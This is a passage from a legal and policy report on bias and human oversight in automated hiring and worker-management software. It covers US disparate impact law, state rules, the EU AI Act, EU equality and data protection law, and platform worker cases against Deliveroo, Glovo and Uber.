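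Defenders start from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the Court first recognised disparate impact. A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma for its better jobs, though employees without one were already doing those jobs well. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.35. The company could comply by dropping the requirement, without counting anyone by race when it hired. Dropping it also opened the jobs to the two thirds of white men who had no diploma. On this account, the law removes only barriers that serve no purpose. Title VII expressly says that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

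Both sides have a point, and much depends on how employers respond to a bad ratio. Software makes the critics' scenario easier to carry out, because a vendor can search thousands of models for one that meets a target, as pymetrics did. But pymetrics applied the same model and cut-off to everyone. *Ricci* itself allows an employer to consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity, though changing individual results afterwards is much harder to defend.

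Employers do not seem to be balancing the results of their hiring software very strictly. More than half of New York City's published audits contained a ratio below 0.8, and the pymetrics records show adverse impact on Black applicants for dozens of positions. If fear of liability reliably produced quotas, such results should be rare. This evidence covers only a few tools and does not rule out that some employers keep quotas.

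### What still binds private employers

An executive order cannot amend a statute, though it can change what federal agencies enforce. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and it still applies to private employers with at least 15 employees. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can sue once the agency closes it. *Mobley* is proceeding on this basis. The Americans with Disabilities Act still bars unjustified tests that screen out disabled people and requires reasonable accommodation. The ban on disparate treatment also remains, so an employer that responds to a poor ratio by favouring one race risks a lawsuit from the people it passed over, and perhaps from the federal government.

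The change in enforcement still matters a great deal for software, because the EEOC can demand applicants' records during an investigation, before anyone has sued. Without its help, applicants have to fight for those records in court, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are doing.

### California, Illinois and Connecticut

Three other states have applied their discrimination laws directly to automated tools. None of them sets a statistical limit or requires an independent audit.

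California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination law, issued regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025. They forbid employers to use an automated system that discriminates on a protected ground, subject to the usual defences. Anyone who performs a function such as screening applicants on an employer's behalf, including through software, counts as the employer's agent. This is close to Judge Lin's reasoning about Workday. Under the regulations, a game that measures reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, so an employer may have to offer an accommodation. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years, twice the earlier period for personnel records.

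The California rules make testing for bias relevant to both a claim and a defence. A court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Suppose an employer finds a ratio of 0.70 for women, removes a question that has little to do with the job, and gets 0.88 when it retests. That record would help its defence. If the employer had found 0.70 and done nothing, the record would be evidence against it. Never testing would also be risky, because a court can consider a lack of testing too. New York City's law, by contrast, lets an employer comply by publishing a bad result without changing the tool.

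The evidence counts only if somebody sues, however, and employers choose their own methods and keep the results private until then. A vendor that claims legal privilege over its tests, as Workday has done, will also find it hard to rely on them in its defence. (Separate privacy regulations on automated decisions start in California on January 1, 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, but only for businesses that the state's privacy law covers.)

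An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Employers there now violate civil rights law if they use AI that "has the effect of" subjecting employees to discrimination, whether or not they intend it, in decisions from recruitment and promotion to discipline and dismissal. They also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, and must give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The amendment does not mention a defence of business necessity, so courts may have to decide how far the ordinary one applies. People can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and then go to court, which neither Colorado act would have let them do for a breach of its own rules.

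Connecticut's AI law began to apply on October 1, 2026. One of its first requirements is that employers disclose whether AI was involved when they give official notice of mass layoffs (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The requirement to notify job applicants begins in October 2027. The law's provision on bias testing resembles California's, which gives employers some reason to look for disparities before an applicant brings a claim.

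## The EU AI Act's rules for employment systems

Colorado repealed its duty to look for discrimination before it took effect, and the EU has postponed a comparable one. Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, vendors must show that hiring software meets a list of requirements before they sell it, somewhat as European law requires for lifts and medical devices. These requirements were due to apply to employment software from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the EU moved the date to December 2, 2027.

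Most governments have responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU started that way too, so readers can trace what happened to the principle of fairness when legislators drafted legal provisions.

### From guideline to statute

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to an expert group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) listed seven requirements. The fifth, "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", covered bias, access for disabled people and consultation with the people a system affects. The guidelines also included procedural fairness, meaning that people should be able to contest a decision and seek redress.

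The preamble to the AI Act recalls all seven requirements, but a preamble binds nobody. The binding versions are scattered through the Act.

| What the guidelines asked for | What the AI Act contains |
|---|---|
| Remove discriminatory bias from data where possible | Vendors must examine their data for bias and act on what they find (Article 10) |
| Processes to check a system's purpose, limits and decisions | Risk management, human oversight and quality management (Articles 9, 14 and 17) |
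| Access for disabled people | Vendors must meet the accessibility requirements of two earlier directives (Article 16) |
| Consult the people affected | Employers must inform workers (Article 26); wider participation is left to voluntary codes |
| Diverse development teams | Voluntary codes only (Article 95) |
| A way to contest decisions and get redress | A right to an explanation and to complain to a regulator (Articles 85 and 86), but no right to a new decision |

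Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the software, do not use the word "fair". Article 10 refers instead to biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". These requirements are less ambitious than the guideline, especially on participation and redress, but each duty belongs to a particular company, which must keep written evidence and can be fined.

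### Which tools the Act covers

Annex III to the Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI in eight areas, including employment. The employment entry covers software for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers software for making decisions about promotion, dismissal and other terms of work, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. The European Commission's *Employment* page explains that such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and that monitoring can undermine privacy.

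According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category on May 19, 2026. The Act's deadline for them had passed more than three months earlier. The draft defines the scope of the employment entry broadly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it includes freelancers and contractors, and an American company that uses a tool to assess candidates in the EU may have to comply.

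Some employment tools are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. A tool can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a person's assessment, or does preparatory work. Software that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The résumé parser described earlier might also qualify. Older applicants lost interviews because it missed their skills, which suggests that a tool with a narrow task can still do harm. If the parser is part of a high-risk ranking tool, its maker must agree in writing to give the ranking tool's vendor the information and technical access the vendor needs.

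The exemption does not cover CV-ranking tools, because it excludes any system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. In one of its examples, the European Commission finds that no exemption applies to software that screens CVs for apprenticeships.

According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool whose output heavily influences who advances may be high-risk even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory. This is nearly the opposite of New York City's rule, under which an employer can avoid the audit requirement by giving the tool's score less weight.

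A vendor that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but the requirement survived the legislative process. Unlike in New York, outsiders should be able to see who has claimed an exemption, though the database will not include vendors that think their product falls outside Annex III altogether.

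Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, however accurate it is, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment too. HireVue would have had trouble defending its old scoring of facial expressions under this rule. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that guesses an applicant's enthusiasm from a written transcript seems to be allowed, although it would be high-risk.

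### What the vendor must do before selling

Suppose a vendor in Munich builds a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and a Spanish retail chain wants to use it to choose which applicants to interview for shop manager jobs. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current version of these duties.

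The vendor starts by identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, the tool might mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which would disadvantage many mothers. The vendor must reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

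The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The vendor must examine the data for bias and take measures against any it finds. If 80% of the successful managers in the data are men, the vendor would have to investigate whether the tool is learning to prefer men. The Act particularly emphasizes feedback loops. If the chain interviews only high scorers and the vendor retrains the tool on the results of those interviews, an early preference for men could grow with each round.

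The vendor must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and the tool must record its operation automatically. The instructions for the employer must cover the tool's accuracy, its known risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. A vendor may try to use "when appropriate" to leave out poor results, although it is hard to see when a breakdown by sex would be inappropriate for a hiring tool.

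The design must also let the chain's recruiters understand a score, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware that people tend to rely too heavily on automated output. (Whether recruiters resist that tendency is a matter for experiments.)

Finally, the vendor of employment software carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), outside assessment bodies currently have a role under Annex III only for biometric systems. The vendor signs a declaration, registers the tool and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. New York City's audits cover much less, but an independent auditor must perform them.

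After the sale, the vendor must monitor the tool and correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if it does not comply. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. But filing a report comes close to admitting a breach, as with Colorado's abandoned reporting duty.

### What the employer must do, and what applicants can ask for

The retail chain has fewer duties, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The chain must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the regulator. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months,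 compared with four years in California.

Before using a high-risk system on its own staff, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The duty does not let them veto the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* shows that it is meant to fill gaps left by older rules on informing and consulting workers. Employers must also tell job applicants when they use such a system to make or help make decisions about them. A private employer generally does not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, because that duty mainly covers public bodies and companies that provide public services, credit or insurance.

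An employer can also become a vendor unintentionally. If the chain has its staff rank CVs with a general chatbot instead of the Munich tool, it may have changed the chatbot's intended purpose into a high-risk one, and it would then owe all the vendor's duties. It would also owe them if it built its own model. Software that lets non-specialists build models is widely available, but Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight such products on hiring data and found that very few showed how results differed between groups. Users mostly had to find and fix bias themselves.

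Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people need these explanations to challenge discriminatory or mistaken decisions. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect is likely to be limited, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right. Like Colorado's right to correct data, the Article 86 right would help an applicant whose CV the software had misread more than an applicant from a group the software marks down.

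It is also unclear whether the right has taken effect. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave August 2, 2026 as the start date, and the July amendments did not mention the right. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments delayed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant who tried to use the right today might well be refused.

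The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*. Fines go to public funds. An applicant can complain to the regulator, but anyone seeking compensation for a lost job has to rely on other law.

### No measure and no threshold

The Act requires the vendor to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but lets the vendor choose both. One company could require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men. Another could require its tool to find qualified women as often as qualified men, and accept a ratio of 0.6 if fewer of the women who applied were qualified. Both could document a credible justification. A regulator might object that a metric is not "appropriate to the intended purpose", but it would have to argue why, because the Act does not specify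 which metric to use.

The Act sets no numerical standard for fairness because the articles that govern employment systems also apply to systems that mark exams, assess creditworthiness and help to control borders, and no single measure of fairness would suit them all. The Act relies on existing law to determine which discrimination is illegal, but that law doesn't set a numerical standard either.

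### How EU equality law judges a disparity

Three EU directives from 2000 and 2006 prohibit discrimination at work based on race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation and sex. A practice is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges decide case by case how large the disadvantage must be and whom to compare.

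A British case shows how far EU law can be from the four-fifths rule. In the 1980s, employees in the United Kingdom, then a member of the EU, could not claim unfair dismissal until they had worked for an employer for two years. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. That is an impact ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule, the usual first test in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice said in *Seymour-Smith* (1999) that this did not look like a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The British judges who then decided the case found that the gap had persisted long enough to need a justification, and a majority accepted the government's.

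The burden of proof can also shift to the employer, who must prove that there was no discrimination once a claimant establishes facts that suggest it. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company could show that they earned less on average than men, but the pay system was so opaque that they could not tell why. The Court held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant wanted to know whom the company had hired. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

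Neither case involved software, though the reasoning fits an employer that cannot explain how its tool ranks people. The claimant still needs some initial evidence of a disparity, which most applicants would struggle to find. National equality bodies may be able to help, because under the European Union's 2026 amendments they can obtain documents created under the AI Act through the regulator when they need them for their work, a route the plaintiffs suing Workday do not have.

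| | AI Act | EU equality law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk | People with a protected characteristic |
| What is measured? | Whatever metrics the vendor defines | Any evidence of a "particular disadvantage" |
| Over which decisions? | Those for which the vendor intends the tool | Those the claimant challenges |
| Against what threshold? | One the vendor considers appropriate | None fixed; an employer may justify a disparity |
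| Who is responsible? | Mainly the vendor, with the employer responsible for use | Usually the employer |
| What follows a failure? | Correction, withdrawal of the product, fines | Compensation or other remedies under national law |

This law guides a vendor's choice of metric but doesn't settle it. Selection rates are a natural starting point, because a claimant would probably start there too. Accuracy measures matter more at the second stage, when the employer has to justify a gap in those rates. If a tool selects fewer women but finds qualified women as often as qualified men, that supports the employer's case but doesn't rule out a claim. Because the employer must show that its practice is necessary, it would also want evidence that the scores predict good work and that it looked for a less harmful alternative.

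### Can software make the judgement?

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no fairness metric can replace this kind of judgement. Their review of the Court of Justice's decisions found no consistent rules for choosing which groups to compare, which statistics to use or how large a gap matters. Judges often relied on common sense to decide who would suffer from a rule. Wachter and colleagues see much of this flexibility as deliberate, because what counts as a fair comparison depends on the case. Algorithms make the judgement harder because they can disadvantage people through combinations of traits that nobody would notice intuitively.

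Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the retail chain, and the tool favours people without gaps in their work history.

| Work history | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 48 of 80 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Gap | 24 of 120 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All applicants | 72 of 200 (36%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

The impact ratio for women is 0.69. But if one compares only people with similar work histories, the disparity disappears. Wachter and colleagues recommend a statistic for this second kind of comparison, called conditional demographic disparity:

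$$\text{CDD} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,(R_i - A_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of applicants in category $i$, $n$ is the total number of applicants, and $R_i$ and $A_i$ are women's shares of the rejected and accepted applicants in that category. Without categories, women make up 57% of the rejected applicants and 41% of the accepted ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. Within each of the two categories in the table, women make up the same share of rejected applicants as of accepted ones, so the result is zero.

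Software can calculate both figures, but which one to use depends on whether the employer is entitled to treat applicants with career gaps differently from those without. A court would have to decide that. Recent practice might matter a great deal for a surgeon and very little for a shop manager. Women are also more likely to have gaps because they more often stop work to care for children.

One practical reply is that a vendor has to choose some test before it releases a product, while courts review the product years later, if at all. If the law sets no threshold, the vendor will apply its own to millions of decisions that no court will ever review. A legal threshold need not replace judgement, since under the American guidelines a ratio below 0.8 only leads to further questions. Wachter and colleagues accept part of this, because they propose their statistic as standard evidence for judges,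 regulators and companies. They object to treating the result as a verdict, and that seems right.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers are too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. A tool that marks people down for something inseparable from a protected characteristic may discriminate directly, which an employer usually cannot justify. Amazon's abandoned tool, which penalised the names of all-female colleges, is a plausible example. Such a case requires much less weighing of statistics, but the employment gaps in the table remain as difficult as before.

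### Technical standards on bias

EU product laws usually leave the details to technical standards. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a vendor follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A vendor may use a different method, but then it has to show that the method meets those requirements.

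The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. The standard is supposed to supply concepts, measures and requirements that the Act leaves out. Work on the Act's standards has run late, which was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

International standards already describe sources of bias and ways to measure it (ISO/IEC TR 24027), and ways to reduce it in machine learning (ISO/IEC TS 12791). ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can be certified as meeting them. None of these standards by itself creates the AI Act's legal presumption of conformity, and a certified management system does not show that a particular tool treats women and men alike.

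Even a finished European standard may leave the important decision to vendors, by requiring them only to choose a fairness measure and explain why. If it instead sets a measure or threshold, a technical committee will have settled a political dispute that legislators avoided. The presumption of conformity also covers only the AI Act, so a court could still find that a tool built to the standard discriminated against an applicant under the equality directives.

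### Why detecting bias needs sensitive data

Suppose 4,000 people apply to the retail chain and it interviews 1,000 of them. Nobody can calculate the selection rate for any ethnic group without knowing the applicants' ethnic origins. If ethnicity were left out of the data, a disparity could still occur, but it would be hidden.

EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other "special categories", with limited exceptions. Health data includes most information about disability. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for sex and age gaps is legally easier. The prohibition is justified because such data can be used to persecute people, as European governments have done.

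The original AI Act let vendors of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this was strictly necessary. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to employers that use those systems, and to vendors and users of other AI. The change makes sense because an employer can introduce bias by how it uses a tool, for example by its choice of cut-off. The change took effect in July, so companies can start testing well before the high-risk duties begin, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the new provision does not require anyone other than the vendor of a high-risk system to look for bias.

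Before using sensitive data to correct bias, a company must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, limit who can see them, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It also may not pass them to "other parties". This could cause difficulty in hiring, because the vendor usually has the model while the employer has the applicants' records, and it may make outside audits harder. Early deletion protects privacy but could leave a later claimant or researcher without data to check.

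Even when the law permits an employer to collect the data, applicants may not provide it. Most applicants in the pymetrics records had not stated their race. An employer in a country where questions about race are rare may get even fewer answers, and people who have experienced discrimination have a good reason not to answer.

### The case for and against the delay

The European Union's amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Under the original timetable, the Munich vendor would have had to certify its own tool in August 2026 without a European standard on bias and, in some countries, without a working regulator to consult. It might have spent heavily on a method that the standard later made obsolete. Vendors would also have interpreted the vague requirements differently, and small companies would have had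 the most difficulty with them. Discrimination and data protection law continued to apply to hiring software during the delay, so applicants still had some protection.

The argument against the postponement is that companies had two years' notice and could have started without the standards. HireVue and pymetrics were testing their models for group differences years before the AI Act existed. Applicants also find the existing protections hard to use because they lack information about the tools, and the Act's documents and notices would have helped provide it. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. This was a sensible compromise, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that software will score their CVs. That duty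 still moved to December 2027 with the others.

The Commission first proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, with a final deadline. Legislators chose a fixed date instead, which gives companies more certainty, but if the standards are late again, companies will again face the deadline without them.

The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, an exemption that may matter more than the 16-month delay. According to the regulation's preamble, selling a single unit in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. If the Munich vendor sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged tool to new customers in 2029 without examining its data for bias under the Act. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030,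 but tools for private employers have no such deadline.

Vendors update software often, so many older tools will probably lose this protection within a few years. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new CVs counts as a significant change to its design. A vendor could keep an old tool current and outside the rules if retraining doesn't count, but if it does, a vendor that wants to avoid the rules has a reason not to retrain a biased model.

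## Platform workers and the right to challenge automated management

The AI Act's high-risk rules will also cover software that allocates work, monitors staff or helps to dismiss them, but not before December 2027. Platforms have used such software for years to manage drivers and couriers who find work through their apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

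An automated management system assesses the same worker every day, whereas a hiring tool usually assesses an applicant once. One assessment can affect the next, because a courier with a low score may get worse shifts, which then make the score harder to raise. In most disputes over these systems, workers have asked how the software reached a decision, whether anybody checked it and how they could contest it, rather than comparing outcomes between groups. They have relied mainly on data protection law, which applies regardless of a worker's race or sex.

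### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing the account through which someone earns a living clearly affects them that significantly.

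The article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision escapes Article 22's "solely" automated category only if somebody with the authority and competence to change it is involved, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "confirm". Suppose software flags 500 drivers for fraud in a week. A reviewer who reads the trip records, phones the drivers and clears 60 of them has taken part in the decision, but one who confirms all 500 flags without opening a file has not. A court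 has to look at what the reviewer did, not just the number of drivers cleared, because the software might have been right about all 500.

The first Article 22 case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerned German credit scores, as Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines*. The Court held in December 2023 that a score can be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a vendor that scores applicants or workers could be making the decision, even though the employer acts on the score.

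### Deliveroo's reliability score

Until late 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts each Monday for the following week. Riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts remained. One statistic counted how often a rider worked at peak times. The other, reliability, fell when a rider missed a booked shift or cancelled it with less than 24 hours' notice.

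Suppose two riders each book ten sessions and miss two, one because she overslept and the other because he joined a strike. Both have a reliability of 80%, and both may have to book later. Three trade unions argued that this was discrimination, and on December 31, 2020 a court in Bologna agreed. It found that the rule, though neutral, put riders who took part in union action at a particular disadvantage, which Italian law treats as discrimination on grounds of belief. The court also criticised the system for treating trivial absences the same as those caused by illness or a child's needs.

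The unions had no figures on how strikers had fared, so they relied on Deliveroo's description of its rules, which excused a few kinds of absence, such as those caused by a fault in the app. The court concluded that Deliveroo could consider why a rider was absent and had chosen not to for strikes. Deliveroo did not show how it calculated the statistics, and the court held this against it, much as the Court of Justice had held an opaque pay system against the employer in *Danfoss*.

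Deliveroo complained that the case had not produced a real example of discrimination, and nobody knows how many shifts strikers lost. But a rule can also harm people by deterring them. If the score had deterred every rider from striking, no striker would have lost shifts, and there would have been no individual victims to identify.

The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. The riders received no money. Deliveroo did not have to change the booking system because it had already dropped it.

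### Glovo's excellence score

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery firm Glovo, also ranked its riders to decide who could book shifts first. Its "excellence score" combined ratings from customers and restaurants with how much riders worked at busy times and how many orders they delivered. The score also favoured riders who accepted orders quickly.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. The company had not properly explained its rider scoring system to riders or made sure that the results were accurate. Riders who lost work because of their scores also had no procedure for getting a person to reconsider. The Garante ordered Foodinho to create one and to prevent discriminatory use of the ratings, since a prejudiced customer can lower a rider's score. The Garante based its findings on an inspection of the company, so no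 rider had to prove a loss.

In October 2022 a 26-year-old rider, Sebastian Galassi, died after a road accident while working for Glovo in Florence. Shortly afterwards Glovo sent him an automated message that it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened a second investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders.

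The standard messages announcing blocked accounts still did not include instructions for contesting the decision. The app had also sent riders' locations to other companies, sometimes when they were not working. The Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages and train the staff who oversee its systems, and it banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. Some of the same faults remained three years after the first fine. The second fine went to the state and amounted to about €143 per rider.

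### The Uber and Ola judgments in Amsterdam

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers, most of them from London, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Two were against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Both companies ran their European data processing from the Netherlands.

In one Uber case, four drivers lost their accounts for alleged fraud. Software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, then two members of a risk team had to confirm the fraud, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", partly because the two employees had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

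The appeal court wanted evidence that the reviewers had made a difference. Uber said that staff in Kraków investigated each signal by hand, but it could not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The same software and two-person rule applied to all four drivers. Uber had not contacted three of them, and the court ruled that software alone had made the decisions in their cases. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

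The other Uber case and the Ola case were about access to data. The drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated ratings, and how Ola produced a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for each driver. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The court granted most of the requests. Companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the general weight of each, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They also had to supply the drivers' data in a machine-readable format, which according to WageIndicator ruled out PDFs.

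In October 2023 a judge found that Uber still had not complied with the order to explain the automated part of its decisions to two of the deactivated drivers. Uber had only sent more information about the human review that the appeal court had dismissed. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber owed the drivers that sum at a rate of €4,000 a day, which amounts to 146 days of non-compliance.

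A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Uber's system suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as those who seemed to take detours to raise the fare. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, the authority found, sometimes closed their accounts permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator, described a "complete absence of human intervention".

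Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That number leaves out temporary suspensions and the other four years. It is fair to point out, though, that the authority based the fine on Uber's turnover and not on what drivers lost. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

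The Amsterdam judgments also left a gap, because the court held that the right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Suppose software recommends closing a driver's account, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on the file and agrees. Under this reading, the driver has no right to know how the software weighed the evidence, although the software may have shaped everything the reviewer saw. Metikoš prefers the broader view of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was only partly automated.

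### The Platform Work Directive

The EU closed this gap for platform workers with a directive it adopted in October 2024. Its rules on algorithmic management cover self-employed people as well as employees. Most of them apply to any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid those rules by adding a human reviewer.

The directive first bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, or to collect data when people are not working. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether somebody will join a union, or to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status or health. These bans would not have stopped Deliveroo's score, because it penalised workers for striking but did not predict whether they would.

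Platforms must tell workers which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions those systems make or support, and the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance. Workers get a concise version of this information by their first day, and their representatives get a detailed one. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with the representatives' involvement, how the systems' decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

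Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. This is stricter than Article 22, which has exceptions for contracts and consent. Suppose a platform suspends Marta, a courier, because her deliveries look suspiciously slow. She must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and she can discuss them with a named contact. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Somebody looking into her case might learn that she was slow because a bridge on her route was closed. If the platform finds that it violated her rights, it has two weeks to correct the decision or, if that is impossible, to compensate her.

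Governments had until December 2, 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) groups with them. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft.

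The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it becomes part of national law. In Germany, Marta would still have to rely on the GDPR. She might also work for a subcontractor while the platform's software assigns her deliveries, which would make it harder to know which company must answer her. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracted labour in German food delivery, as does the chamber that represents Germany's state governments.

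Ordinary employees do not have these rights, although many of them also work under such software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workers. The request does not oblige the Commission to legislate, and no such directive is in force. Spain has a narrower national rule. Since 2021, works councils at any company, not just platforms, have had the right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

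### California's two bills

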